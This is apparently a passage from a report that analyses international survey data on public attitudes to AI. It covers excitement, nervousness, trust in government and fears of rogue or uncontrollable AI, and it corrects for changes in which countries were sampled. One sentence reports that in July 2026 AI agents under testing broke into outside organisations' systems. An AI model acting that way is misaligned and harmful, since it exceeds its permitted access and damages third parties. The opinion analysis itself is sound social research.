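Ipsos does not survey the same countries every year, so its average can move even if nobody changes their mind. When a country with a result of *x* drops out of a set of *n* countries whose average is *A*, the average changes by

(*A* − *x*) / (*n* − 1).

In the 30 countries that took part in the Ipsos survey in both 2024 and 2025, the average share of people excited about AI products was 52% each year. The published average fell from 53% to 52%, which Stanford HAI reports as a decline in excitement, but the two figures cover different sets of countries. The published results for 2025 don't include China, where 80% were excited in 2024, and this lowered the average by 0.9 points. They also don't include New Zealand, where 43% were excited, and this raised the average by 0.3 points.

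The remedy is to follow only countries that were in every wave. This table does so for the 24 countries that Ipsos surveyed both before and after ChatGPT's release, all of which stayed in the survey until at least 2025. The figures for 2022 come from subtracting the changes that Ipsos published from its 2023 results:

| Wave | Nervous | More benefits than drawbacks | Excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 39.0% | 49.2% | no figure |
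| 2023 | 50.7% | 52.5% | 51.8% |
| 2024 | 49.5% | 52.5% | 50.0% |
| 2025 | 51.5% | 53.5% | 49.5% |

Between 2023 and 2025, nervousness and belief in AI's benefits each rose by about 1 point, and excitement fell by about 2. These changes were all much smaller than the first jump.

Stanford HAI reports a larger increase in the share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks, from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. The start of this report quotes that 59% figure, but Ipsos (2025) gives 56%. Stanford HAI added Chinese data that Ipsos had supplied separately, but this cannot explain the difference, because adding China to the other 30 countries would have raised the average only to 57% even if every Chinese respondent had agreed with the statement. The lower figure is safer to use, and it puts the year's increase at about 1 point.

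In 2026 the movement on this question was downward. Of the 28 countries that Ipsos could compare with the year before, 17 had become less likely to see more benefits than drawbacks. That is only a weak sign of a decline. If opinion had stayed the same everywhere and each result had moved up or down by chance, 17 or more of the 28 would have fallen about one time in six. (The evidence would be somewhat stronger if several of the other 11 countries had not moved at all.)

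Excitement about AI appears to have fallen in 2026 by more than the published average shows. That average slipped only from 52% to 51%, but it was lifted by China's return to the survey at 83% and by India's rise from 65% to 79%. Without those two countries, average excitement fell from about 52% in 2025 to about 49% in 2026. The 3-point fall is approximate because the remaining countries still differ slightly between the two years.

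India needs separate treatment because its results vary widely from year to year. Nervousness there was 58% in 2023, 51% in 2024, 65% in 2025 and 63% in 2026. Stanford HAI reports that the 14-point rise between 2024 and 2025 was the sharpest in any country, but half of it reversed the previous year's fall. In 2023 and 2025, Ipsos interviewed about 1,800 Indians face to face and 400 online, all in urban areas. A change in that mix, or in the towns that interviewers visited, could shift the national figure even if opinions stayed the same.

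### Whether countries have drawn apart

The jump in nervousness was larger in the West than elsewhere. Of the 24 countries, ten are in Europe, and these can be grouped with Australia, Canada and the United States. The other eleven are Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico, Peru, Japan, Malaysia, South Korea, South Africa and Turkey. The averages for the two groups are:

| Wave | Nervous, West | Nervous, elsewhere | More benefits, West | More benefits, elsewhere |
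|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 40% | 38% | 40% | 60% |
| 2023 | 54% | 47% | 43% | 63% |
| 2024 | 52% | 47% | 44% | 62% |
| 2025 | 54% | 49% | 46% | 63% |

Before ChatGPT's release, people in the West were hardly more nervous about AI than people elsewhere, but they were already much less likely to think that AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The gap in nervousness opened in 2023 and has stayed at about 5 or 6 points. The gap on benefits narrowed from 20 points to 17, because Western publics became more positive while the others stayed near their 2023 levels.

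Individual countries took very different paths within these averages:

| Country | Statement | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Nervous | 52% | 53% | 54% | 47% |
| | More benefits | 57% | 59% | 62% | 64% |
| South Korea | Nervous | 31% | 44% | 40% | 40% |
| | More benefits | 62% | 66% | 66% | 67% |
| Germany | Nervous | 37% | 46% | 44% | 46% |
| | More benefits | 37% | 42% | 47% | 49% |
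| Great Britain | Nervous | 49% | 65% | 64% | 61% |
| | More benefits | 38% | 46% | 46% | 43% |

South Africans were initially as nervous about AI as Americans, but later became less nervous than they had been before ChatGPT's release and more convinced of AI's benefits. If growing familiarity turned people against AI, one would expect the opposite. But Ipsos interviewed only about 500 South Africans in each of the 2023 and 2025 waves, and they came from the better-connected part of the population. With samples that small, the 7-point drop in nervousness between 2024 and 2025 is barely larger than chance could produce.

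The share of South Koreans excited about AI fell from 76% in 2023 to 69% in 2025, but the public still believed in its benefits. People can therefore become less excited about AI without concluding that it does more harm than good.

Germans became more positive about AI's benefits in every wave, gaining 12 points in total. They were level with the British in 2022 and 6 points ahead by 2025. European countries therefore do not share a single trend, and a country can become steadily less wary while remaining among the warier ones worldwide.

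In Great Britain, the early gain has disappeared. Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) reports that 38% of people saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI in 2026, the same share as before ChatGPT's release. The share who are nervous about AI has risen by 13 points since then, to 62%. Excitement fell by 8 points in one year, to 29%. Ipsos suggests that AI may not be living up to the hype for British people, only 35% of whom say it has profoundly changed their daily lives. This explanation is plausible, but the survey did not test it.

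Excitement also fell by 5 points in both Canada and the United States between 2025 and 2026. Together with the rise in India, this could be the start of a wider split between wary and enthusiastic countries. But excitement seems to have fallen by about 2 points in the other countries as well, so the decline was not confined to English-speaking countries.

### The United States

Opinion has the best documentation in the United States, where Pew has asked its question about concern and excitement every year since 2021. The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026. Those two figures might suggest that Americans have been turning against AI by about 3 points a year. The results by age, in Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026), show something else:

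| More concerned than excited | Ages 18–29 | Ages 30–49 | Ages 50–64 | Ages 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Nearly all of the rise happened between 2022 and 2023, when concern went up by 13 to 16 points in every age group. Since then, the unweighted average of the four groups has stayed between 50% and 53%. This matches the Ipsos series. Pew found almost no change between 2021 and 2022, which makes it more likely that the jump in the Ipsos data came after ChatGPT's release than earlier in the eighteen months between waves.

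The total held steady, but from 2023 to 2026 concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. In 2021 the youngest adults were the least concerned group, and 25% of them were more excited than concerned. By 2026 that share had fallen to 11%, and the youngest adults were more concerned than every other age group except people over 65.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on its surveys with Bentley University, reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Pessimism is therefore close to its 2023 level. In 2026, 52% say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 9% say that it does more good.

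Young adults again account for much of the change. The share of Americans aged 18 to 29 who think AI does more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of this group who expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 62% to 75%, and the share who do not trust businesses at all to use AI responsibly rose from 29% to 41%.

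Ignorance probably doesn't explain this. Gallup found that 70% of Americans call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024, and that familiarity has grown in every age group. Americans have come to think worse of AI's effects even as they have become less likely to say that it does worse than people at driving a car or giving medical and financial advice. Semafor reports that Americans also widely disapprove of data centres, a complaint that has little to do with how well chatbots work.

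### Where the record is thin

Evidence of change in India, China, Brazil and African countries comes from international surveys with a few waves each, rather than from long national series like Pew's. The Ipsos results include China only in some years. The share of Chinese respondents excited about AI was 80% in 2024 and 83% in 2026, and Stanford HAI reports that the share who see more benefits than drawbacks rose 9 points between 2022 and 2025. Enthusiasm in China shows no sign of fading, although respondents' caution about criticising a national priority could keep the figures high in every wave.

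Among the large middle-income countries, Brazil is the clearest case of opinion cooling toward AI. Nervousness rose from 35% before ChatGPT's release to 51% in 2023, then eased to 46% in 2025. Excitement fell from 66% in 2023 to 57% in 2025, and belief in AI's benefits rose to 64%, then fell almost to its starting point. South Africa is the only African country Ipsos has tracked, so its data cannot show whether opinion has changed in Kenya, Nigeria or Ethiopia.

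The polls were also taken too early to show any effect of the AI security incidents revealed in July 2026, when AI agents undergoing tests turned out to have broken into outside organisations' systems. Ipsos and Pew had finished their interviews before July, and Gallup finished its World Poll interviews during that month, so at most its last few respondents could have heard the news. The incidents may have changed minds, because they resembled the warnings about loss of control more closely than anything a chatbot user would normally see.

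### Fading or lasting

Exposure to AI does not seem to have worn away optimism outside the West. In a 2023 Ipsos survey, people in South Korea, Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia were the most likely to say that AI had profoundly changed their daily lives. Between 71% and 73% said so, compared with 31% in Belgium, Ireland and Sweden. Over the next two years, excitement fell in South Korea but held steady in Thailand and rose in Indonesia and Malaysia. The share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose at least slightly in all four countries, including from 78% to 85% in Indonesia.

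The optimistic regions have not moved together, as average excitement over the same period shows. Here the West includes Ireland, which joined the series in 2023:

| Region | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand | 74% | 71% | 76% |
| Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru | 62% | 59% | 57% |
| Fourteen Western countries | 41% | 40% | 40% |

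Excitement about AI seems to be fading in Latin America. At the rate of the past two years, it would take about eight more years to fall to the Western level, though two years are far too few for such a forecast. Part of the decline may come from the samples. As more people go online, a panel of "connected" Brazilians or Peruvians should include more of the poorer and less educated people who tend to be warier of AI. Average excitement would then fall even if nobody's opinion had changed. The same process should also have lowered the results in Indonesia and Thailand, but it did not.

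In East and Southeast Asia, the evidence suggests a lasting difference. People in South Korea and China were already unusually hopeful about AI in the World Risk Poll, before ChatGPT's release, and remained so after several years of heavy use. Southeast Asian optimism has a shorter record and comes from less representative samples, but within those samples it has persisted through three years of chatbot use. India's figures are too erratic to show whether any difference is lasting, and most of Africa lacks repeated polls.

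Optimism about AI in countries such as Indonesia and Thailand may not be permanent. In 2021 young Americans resembled the publics there: they were connected, comparatively excited about AI and less worried than older Americans. They remained less worried than their elders for two years after ChatGPT's release, but their concern then rose by 16 points between 2024 and 2026. In 2024 there was as little sign of a coming change among young Americans as there was in Indonesia or Thailand in 2025.

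## Why publics differ

Pollsters and researchers have proposed at least six reasons why some publics are keener on AI than others: expected economic gain, use of AI at work, faith in science, a younger population, a wish to change the existing order, and trust in one's own government to regulate AI. They offer these to explain the differences that remain after allowing for who took part in the surveys and how people tend to answer. Whether optimism about AI lasts depends partly on the reasons for it. An Indonesian who likes AI because she expects it to make her country richer could change her mind after a few disappointing years, while a neighbour who likes it because it saves him time at work might not.

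Few studies can distinguish between these explanations. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI, of which only about a tenth compared countries and more than a quarter covered the United States. A study of one country may find that people who trust their government are keener on AI than their compatriots are, but it cannot show that trust is why Indonesians are keener on AI than Americans.

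### Expected economic gain

Ipsos favoured an economic explanation in its 2025 report *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*. It found that the countries most excited about AI, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, tended to be those that most expected it to benefit their economies.

The 2026 Ipsos survey only partly supports this explanation. A majority expected AI to improve the national economy in just two of the 32 countries, China (77%) and India (65%). Both publics were also among the most excited, which fits the explanation. But in Indonesia, one of Ipsos's examples, 76% were excited and only 38% expected AI to improve the economy, so at least half of the excited Indonesians did not expect that improvement.

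A weaker version of the explanation is still possible. In 2025, Ipsos compared the share of people who expected AI to improve the economy with the share who expected it to make the economy worse, and the first share can be larger even if most people expect neither. Fear of loss may also matter more than hope of gain, since Americans are among the least excited publics and the most likely to expect economic harm. But South Koreans are an exception, because they are excited about AI despite being among the most likely to expect it to destroy jobs and widen inequality.

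People may also be thinking of their own gains when they say that AI products excite them. In the average country in 2025, 31% expected AI to improve the national job market and 35% expected it to do harm, but 38% thought their own job would improve and only 16% thought it would get worse. More than half expected AI to save them time. An Indonesian could reasonably be excited about these personal gains without having any view about economic growth. People may also give hopeful answers about the economy because they already like AI.

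### Use of AI at work

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, compared emerging and advanced economies. They surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, with funding from the University of Melbourne and the consulting company KPMG. The survey ran from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. The two groups differed on every measure:

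| | Emerging economies | Advanced economies |
|---|---|---|
| Trust AI systems | 57% | 39% |
| Accept the use of AI | 84% | 65% |
| Use AI regularly | 80% | 58% |
| Employees who use AI regularly at work | 72% | 49% |
| Have had some training in AI | 50% | 32% |
| Say they can use AI effectively | 74% | 51% |

"Accept" here means accepting that society uses AI, not accepting any stated chance of harm.

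People in emerging economies both use AI more and trust it more, so experience at work may be what wins them over. Over half of the employees in the study said that AI had improved their performance. However, the difference in use is too small to account for the whole difference in trust. Suppose that users trust AI equally often in both groups of countries, and so do non-users. If half of users and 24% of non-users trust it, the result for advanced economies is 39%, as in the survey. With more users, the emerging economies would reach only 45%, which covers 6 points of the 18-point gap. Even if no non-user trusted AI at all, the emerging economies would reach only 54%, still short of the actual 57%. (Heavier use by each user in emerging economies could explain somewhat more.)

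The survey also found that people who were young, well paid or university-educated trusted AI more and used it more. Online samples in poorer countries contain too many such people, which probably widens the gaps in the table. Using AI does not reliably make people enthusiastic about it. Young Americans have become much more worried about AI since 2024, and Gallup found that people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to fear more for the future.

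### Faith in science and technology

Some people may like AI because they like new technology in general. *Conditional Values* tests this with data from the World Values Survey, an international academic survey of beliefs. The study is a preprint that no journal has reviewed, and it uses provisional data from 40,960 people in 24 countries. The survey question was whether AI is good or bad for humanity, which is broader than the Ipsos statements about products. After weighting, 47% of respondents said good, 35% said bad and 12% had not heard of AI. The rest didn't know or gave no answer.

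The paper sorts the countries into three groups according to their people's values, without using their answers about AI. It gives the share of favourable answers among people who said either good or bad. In the table, the last column multiplies this share by the proportion who gave either answer rather than saying they had not heard of AI:

| Countries | Good for humanity, among those who judged | Judged AI rather than not having heard of it | Good for humanity, including those who had not heard of it |
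|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia, Morocco | 65.7% | 82.5% | about 54% |
| Bolivia, Colombia, Guatemala, Ivory Coast, Kenya, Malaysia, Nigeria, Pakistan, Peru, South Africa | 57.3% | 87.0% | about 50% |
| Andorra, Canada, Greece, Japan, Singapore, Slovakia, Sweden, Taiwan, Thailand, United States | 61.0% | 94.2% | about 57% |

The first group drops from first place to second when people who had not heard of AI are counted. These figures are approximate and leave out people who answered "don't know".

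To find out what predicts a favourable answer, the researchers built a model from many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. They trained it on 287 other survey items, without country labels, and tested it on respondents left out of the training. The best predictor was whether people thought science and technology were making the world better or worse. The researchers also fitted ten models for each country, and in all 24 countries this question was among the ten most useful predictors in at least one model.

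Even the best predictor, the science question, adds only a little to the model's accuracy. Given one person who called AI good and one who called it bad, the model identified them correctly 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Without the science question, it was correct 75% of the time.

Faith in science also explains differences between people better than differences between countries. Swedes who believe in science, for example, are more likely than other Swedes to think well of AI. But Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco are the group with the least optimism about science, and people there who gave a view on AI were the most favourable to it. The study found no clear link between the two attitudes within that group, so faith in science does not explain why people there think well of AI. When the researchers trained a model on 23 countries and tested it on the one left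 out, it did little better than guessing in these four.

### Age and the wish for change

Ipsos found that a country's median age did not explain the differences, even though younger people are often keener on AI and poorer countries tend to have younger populations. Across the 30 countries in 2025, 61% of Generation Z, the youngest group, trusted AI not to discriminate, compared with 44% of baby boomers, the oldest. If those rates held everywhere, a country made up entirely of Generation Z would be only 17 points more trusting than one made up entirely of baby boomers. The actual gap between Thailand and Sweden was 50 points, so age could explain only a small part of it.

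Another explanation, which Ipsos offered in 2026, is that some publics want to protect the status quo while others want to change it. On this view, people in comfortable countries see AI as a threat to what they have, while people elsewhere see it as a chance to get ahead. This fits Canada and India, but not South Korea, a rich country where people are excited about AI.

This explanation also implies that, within a country, people with little to protect should welcome AI more than their better-off compatriots do, but surveys usually find the reverse. *Conditional Values* found that in the ten-country group that includes the United States and Sweden, people with more education and resources were more favourable to AI. Ipsos could reply that the contrast is about a country's overall mood, which even its poorer citizens may share. Testing that would require surveys to ask separately, before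 mentioning AI, whether people want change.

### Trust in government

People may be more relaxed about AI if they think their government will keep it under control. In 2025, 54% of people in the average country told Ipsos that they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. Americans were the least trusting, and Ipsos suggested that this could account for some of their nervousness. Stanford HAI reports that Southeast Asian publics are both the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it. These are the results for eleven of the 30 countries:

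| Country | Trust own government to regulate AI | Excited | Nervous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 81% | 67% | 58% |
| Indonesia | 76% | 80% | 43% |
| Chile | 67% | 53% | 60% |
| India | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Argentina | 61% | 43% | 46% |
| Turkey | 48% | 67% | 58% |
| South Korea | 46% | 69% | 40% |
| Canada | 40% | 31% | 64% |
| Hungary | 33% | 44% | 55% |
| Japan | 32% | 46% | 29% |
| United States | 31% | 38% | 64% |

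Across all 30 countries, trust has a correlation of 0.71 with excitement but only 0.04, or almost none, with nervousness. Japan, which has little trust and the least nervousness of any country, has a large effect on the second figure. Without Japan, the correlation is −0.15, a weak tendency for nervousness to be lower where trust is higher.

This result is odd if trust works by reassuring people, because reassurance should make them less nervous. Low trust may help explain why Americans are not excited about AI, but these figures are little evidence that it explains why they are nervous.

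Distrust can also make AI more attractive. *Conditional Values* distinguishes people who welcome AI because they trust institutions to manage it from people who might welcome it as a replacement for officials they consider biased or corrupt. The survey had no question about whether people wanted AI to replace anyone, so the paper could not test the second idea. But Ipsos found that in Mexico 73% trusted AI not to discriminate and only 53% trusted other people not to. In South Korea the figures were 52% and 33%. People in both countries are excited about AI. In Poland the gap was wider, at 58% to 33%, but Poles were slightly less excited than the average public.

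### What a correlation across 30 countries can show

A correlation of 0.71 is too strong to put down to chance. With 30 countries, two unrelated measures would show a correlation stronger than 0.36 in either direction only about one time in twenty. The true strength is uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.47 to 0.85 if the countries were independent of one another.

The countries are not independent data points, because neighbouring countries share history, media and trade. Much of the correlation comes from Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and without them it falls to 0.53. Anything else these four countries have in common, such as fast-growing use of digital services, could produce a similar pattern.

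Another Ipsos statement shows how misleading a strong correlation can be. Respondents also said whether they knew which types of products and services use AI. Across the 30 countries, the share who said they did has a correlation of 0.95 with excitement, far higher than trust has. Among countries with similar levels of claimed knowledge, trust no longer predicts excitement at all. (The correlation that remains is about −0.1.)

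People's claims to know about AI are doubtful evidence that knowledge makes them enthusiastic. In the Ipsos survey, 65% of Indians and 38% of Japanese said they knew which products use AI. Pew Research Center, with broader samples, found in the same year that about half of Japanese adults had heard a lot about AI, compared with 14% of Indians. The Ipsos figures may partly reflect who took part and how readily people agree with statements, both of which would also raise reported excitement.

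Following the same people over time would provide better evidence by showing whether those who lose trust in their government later lose enthusiasm for AI. A pollster could also tell a random half of respondents that economists expect AI to bring their country large gains, then ask everyone how they feel about AI. If the two halves answered alike, expected gains would be a less likely cause.

### After a disappointment or an accident

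The explanations imply different things about the future. No survey has tested the predictions in this table, which follow from the logic of each explanation taken alone:

| Reason for optimism | If the expected gains do not arrive | If a serious accident occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Expected economic gain | Falls, most of all in China and India | Changes little unless the accident hurts the economy |
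| Use of AI at work | Lasts as long as the tools save people time | Changes little unless it involves similar tools |
| Faith in science | Declines slowly | Changes little if people see a fault that engineers can fix |
| Young population | Changes little | Changes little |
| Wish to change the existing order | Falls, because AI has not brought the change | Could fall, or survive among people who still see no better route to change |
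| Trust in own government | Changes little unless people blame the government | Depends on how the government responds |

An accident would be especially informative about trust. If handled badly, it could reduce optimism more in Singapore or Indonesia, where trust in government is high, than in the United States, where few people trust the government. A government that responded well might keep its public's confidence. But most governments have little control over companies in the United States or China, and people who trust their own regulators may not realize this until something goes wrong.

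## What polls find when they ask about catastrophe

Pollsters ask about AI catastrophe far less often than they ask how people feel about AI. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, an online inventory of 1,785 survey questions from 50 countries, has 161 questions from 37 countries on general feelings, but only 33 in its four groups on extinction, catastrophe and loss of control. The two largest of these groups have 13 questions on concern about extinction or catastrophe and 12 on concern about superintelligence and loss of control. Average agreement was 49% in the catastrophe group and 62% in the loss-of-control group, but each figure combines differently worded questions from three organisations. Each of the two groups covers only ten of the 50 countries. The inventory does not list which ten, so they might include no poor country.

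Most of the published national results come from two other yearly Ipsos surveys, one about predictions for the coming year and one about threats to security. Both mainly use the same kind of online sample as the AI Monitor.

### A rogue program and an asteroid

In 2022 Ipsos asked 24,471 adults in 34 countries what they expected to happen in 2023. In the average country, 27% thought it likely that a rogue AI program would cause problems around the world, almost unchanged from a year earlier, according to the World Economic Forum's *Here's which countries are fearful of AI* (2023). India, Indonesia and China were well above the average.

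Ipsos repeated the question in October and November 2023 with 25,292 adults, again in 34 countries. Ipsos' *Global Advisor Predictions 2024* (2023) describes "a rogue artificial intelligence program that can't be shut down" and causes "significant havoc". One chart places the havoc "globally" and another "in my country", so it is unclear which wording respondents saw. The average share who thought this likely rose to 35%, while 46% thought it unlikely.

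The table gives the results for fourteen countries. The 2022 figures come from subtracting the changes that Ipsos published, so rounding could put them out by a point. The third column is the share who thought it likely, in the same 2023 survey, that an asteroid would hit the Earth in the coming year:

| Country | Rogue AI likely, 2022 | Rogue AI likely, 2023 | Asteroid likely, 2023 | Rogue AI minus asteroid, 2023 |
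|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 53% | 58% | 42% | 16 |
| India | 53% | 52% | 46% | 6 |
| Indonesia | 47% | 51% | 43% | 8 |
| China | 36% | 48% | 36% | 12 |
| Turkey | 34% | 43% | 30% | 13 |
| South Africa | 36% | 42% | 22% | 20 |
| Thailand | 42% | 40% | 30% | 10 |
| Brazil | 28% | 39% | 22% | 17 |
| South Korea | 29% | 38% | 17% | 21 |
| United States | 25% | 35% | 18% | 17 |
| Canada | 17% | 33% | 17% | 16 |
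| Germany | 32% | 31% | 13% | 18 |
| Great Britain | 21% | 31% | 15% | 16 |
| Japan | 18% | 23% | 10% | 13 |
| Country average | 27% | 35% | 22% | 13 |

In many of the countries where people are most excited about AI, people were also the most likely to expect a rogue program. Among Indians who called it either likely or unlikely, 71% said it was likely, though more than a quarter of Indians gave neither answer. Weighting the 34 countries by population would raise the 2023 result from 35% to about 44%, because India and China together have more than half of their total population.

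Opinion in the wary countries moved closer to opinion elsewhere. In the 31 countries that took part in both years, the average share rose by 7 points, and the share fell only in India, Thailand and Germany. Canada's share nearly doubled. The gap between India and the United States shrank from 28 points to 17 in a year.

The asteroid results make it doubtful that the national differences have much to do with AI. People in Malaysia, the Philippines, India, Indonesia and China were the most likely to expect a rogue program, and also the most likely to expect an asteroid. Across all 34 countries, the two answers have a correlation of 0.89. Indians were more than four times as likely as Japanese people to expect an asteroid. A few respondents may have known that small asteroids hit the atmosphere every year, but that can hardly explain so large a gap. People in some countries probably call almost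 any event likely. Of Indonesians, 87% thought that women in their country would be paid the same as men for the same work in 2024, compared with 27% of Germans.

If the asteroid question measures that habit, subtracting it leaves India and Indonesia below the average, and South Korea, South Africa and Germany above it. The subtraction is crude, because it cancels out the answer of an Indian who really did expect a rogue program but also called an asteroid likely out of habit. Even so, the raw ranking is not good evidence that Indians expect an AI disaster more than Germans do.

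As a measure of optimism, the survey also asked whether AI would create many new jobs in the respondent's country. Countries where more people expected new jobs also tended to have more people who expected a rogue AI program to cause havoc (a correlation of 0.77). Among countries with similar answers about asteroids, however, the correlation is only 0.06, which suggests that the more hopeful publics in that comparison expect about as much trouble from rogue AI as the others do.

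### A defence system out of control

The other Ipsos survey, for the Halifax International Security Forum, comes closer to this report's definition of AI catastrophe risk. Ipsos asks respondents how real they consider the threat of an AI-based defence system "becoming a threat to humanity by breaking free of human control". They can call it very real, somewhat real, not much of a threat or not real at all, and the published figures combine the first two answers.

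Ipsos' *Attack of the drones* (2023) reports that an average of 60% of respondents across 30 countries considered the threat real, from 45% in Sweden to 76% in Indonesia. The average was still 60% in 2024 and was 62% in 2025 (Ipsos, 2025). That was slightly higher than the 60% who considered a major health epidemic a real threat in 2025, five years after the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

The 2024 wave covered 22,989 people, and Bricker (2024), in *World Affairs*, gives the national results. They can be set beside the share who were excited about AI products in 2025, for the eleven countries whose trust in government the previous section listed. The last column is the share who thought there was a real threat of a nuclear, biological or chemical attack somewhere in the world:

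| Country | Excited about AI products, 2025 | AI defence system a real threat, 2024 | Nuclear, biological or chemical attack a real threat, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 80% | 77% | 75% |
| South Korea | 69% | 54% | 61% |
| Singapore | 67% | 66% | 80% |
| Turkey | 67% | 74% | 84% |
| India | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Chile | 53% | 62% | 72% |
| Japan | 46% | 58% | 78% |
| Hungary | 44% | 52% | 70% |
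| Argentina | 43% | 54% | 73% |
| United States | 38% | 60% | 78% |
| Canada | 31% | 56% | 74% |

Again, the more excited publics saw more danger. In the five most excited countries, an average of 69% considered the AI threat real, compared with 56% in the five least excited. This time a general readiness to see threats does not explain the difference, because the two groups' averages for nuclear, biological and chemical attacks were almost the same, at 74% and 75%. Adding Thailand and Malaysia, which were also very excited, to the first group would hardly change either of its averages. In India and Indonesia, about as many people considered an escaped AI system a real threat as said the same of one of these attacks, whereas in the United States the share was 18 points lower for AI.

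Publics that are excited about AI see more danger from it than others do in the comparison with weapons, but expect no more from rogue AI in the comparison with asteroids. Neither comparison suggests that they see less danger. South Korea is a partial exception, because it is very excited about AI but below the 30-country average of 60% on the AI threat. However, South Koreans were also unusually relaxed about attacks with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, despite having a nuclear-armed neighbour, so they may be slow to call any threat real.

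The question is about a weapon, though, and the title of the 2023 summary suggests that even Ipsos was thinking of drones. Someone who pictures a drone attacking the wrong village may call the threat real without believing that AI could kill everyone or permanently take control. The phrase "threat to humanity" should make that reading less likely, but Ipsos did not ask people what they had in mind.

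Thinking that a threat is real is also different from worrying about it. Bricker (2023), in *World Affairs*, reports how worried people in the same 30 countries were about four uses of AI:

| Use of AI | Indonesia | Country average | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 81% | 69% | 54% |
| Hacking tools that could damage infrastructure | 83% | 74% | 55% |
| Deepfakes that spread disinformation | 89% | 75% | 55% |
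| Surveillance that violates privacy | 84% | 73% | 56% |

On all four, Indonesians were the most worried public and Indians the least. Yet in the same wave, 63% of Indians said that the threat from an escaped defence system was real, slightly more than in the average country. Their low worry on those four questions shows that they weren't giving the most alarming answer every time. One explanation is that many of them thought they would be safe. In India, 70% were confident that their government could protect people if such a system broke free, the highest share in any country and far above the average of 43%. But 65% of Indonesians were also confident, and they were still the most worried.

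### The Elders, Public First and GlobeScan

Three other international surveys mention AI among several threats, but their published results say little about individual countries.

The Elders, a group of former national leaders and other public figures, commissioned a poll in August 2024 in the United States, South Africa, Brazil, India and Indonesia. The Elders' *Existential threats* reports that 60% of respondents saw AI as a significant threat and that 29% said they had little or no knowledge of its risks. More respondents saw climate change (76%) and pandemics (71%) as significant threats. The summary gives some national results for climate change and nuclear weapons but none for AI.

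The overall figure of 60% still implies a minimum for the four non-developer countries combined. Each of the five countries supplied about 2,000 of the 10,659 respondents, so Americans make up roughly a fifth of the total. If The Elders counted every respondent equally, at least about half of the respondents in the other four countries must have called AI a significant threat, even if every American did. If half of the Americans did, the share elsewhere was about 62%.

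These people may not have had catastrophe in mind. In the same poll, 81% were worried that automation would destroy jobs, and 80% feared cyberattacks that use AI. The phrase "significant threat" can cover large-scale unemployment as well as mass death or loss of control.

GlobeScan's *Putting AI Concerns in Perspective* (2023) asked a stricter question and found much less alarm. Across 31 countries and territories, including China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Egypt, 26% called AI a "very serious" global challenge, while 64% said the same about climate change. Much of the gap between this 26% and The Elders' 60% is probably due to the word "very", although the countries and dates also differ. Both surveys put AI well behind climate change.

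The British research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries in 2026. *AI becomes a top global concern*, by Zhang and Johnson, reports that just over a third of respondents placed the development of AI among their main concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. Loss of human control over advanced AI was one of the most common fears, alongside job losses and misuse, and many described AI "taking control" as a major source of anxiety.

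The 15 countries polled included Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam, all middle-income. Zhang and Johnson report that Nigerians were the most likely to expect AI to improve society on balance, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil, while Americans and Canadians were the most negative. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* describes the same divide between wary Western countries and optimistic emerging ones. Neither article breaks down the fear of losing control by country. The third of all respondents who name AI as a main concern could be a third in every country, or a majority in Canada and very few people in Nigeria. So the poll shows that many respondents fear losing control, but not whether Nigerians or Vietnamese share that fear.

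### The Chinese pause figure

The Elders also state that 79% of Chinese respondents think AI development should pause. They attribute this figure to what they call desk research on existing data, and they don't give the survey's name, date or wording. Their own poll did not cover China. If the figure is correct, the public most excited about AI products also overwhelmingly wants AI development to pause.

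Two other studies of Chinese opinion found far less support. In 2023 the Center for Long-term AI, a research organisation in Beijing, surveyed people in China about an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. According to Jamestown Foundation's *Survey*, 27.4% supported that pause and another 5.65% wanted a six-month pause on all large AI models. The combined 33% is less than half the share The Elders report.

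The Jamestown study surveyed students at two elite universities and found less support for a pause than two American polls had, the lower of which found 51%. A version of the study on the online forum LessWrong, also called *Survey*, reports that the sample was 1,028 students at Peking and Tsinghua universities and that 80% of them expected AI to bring society more benefit than harm. These students are not typical of the Chinese public, but many will go on to build or regulate AI.

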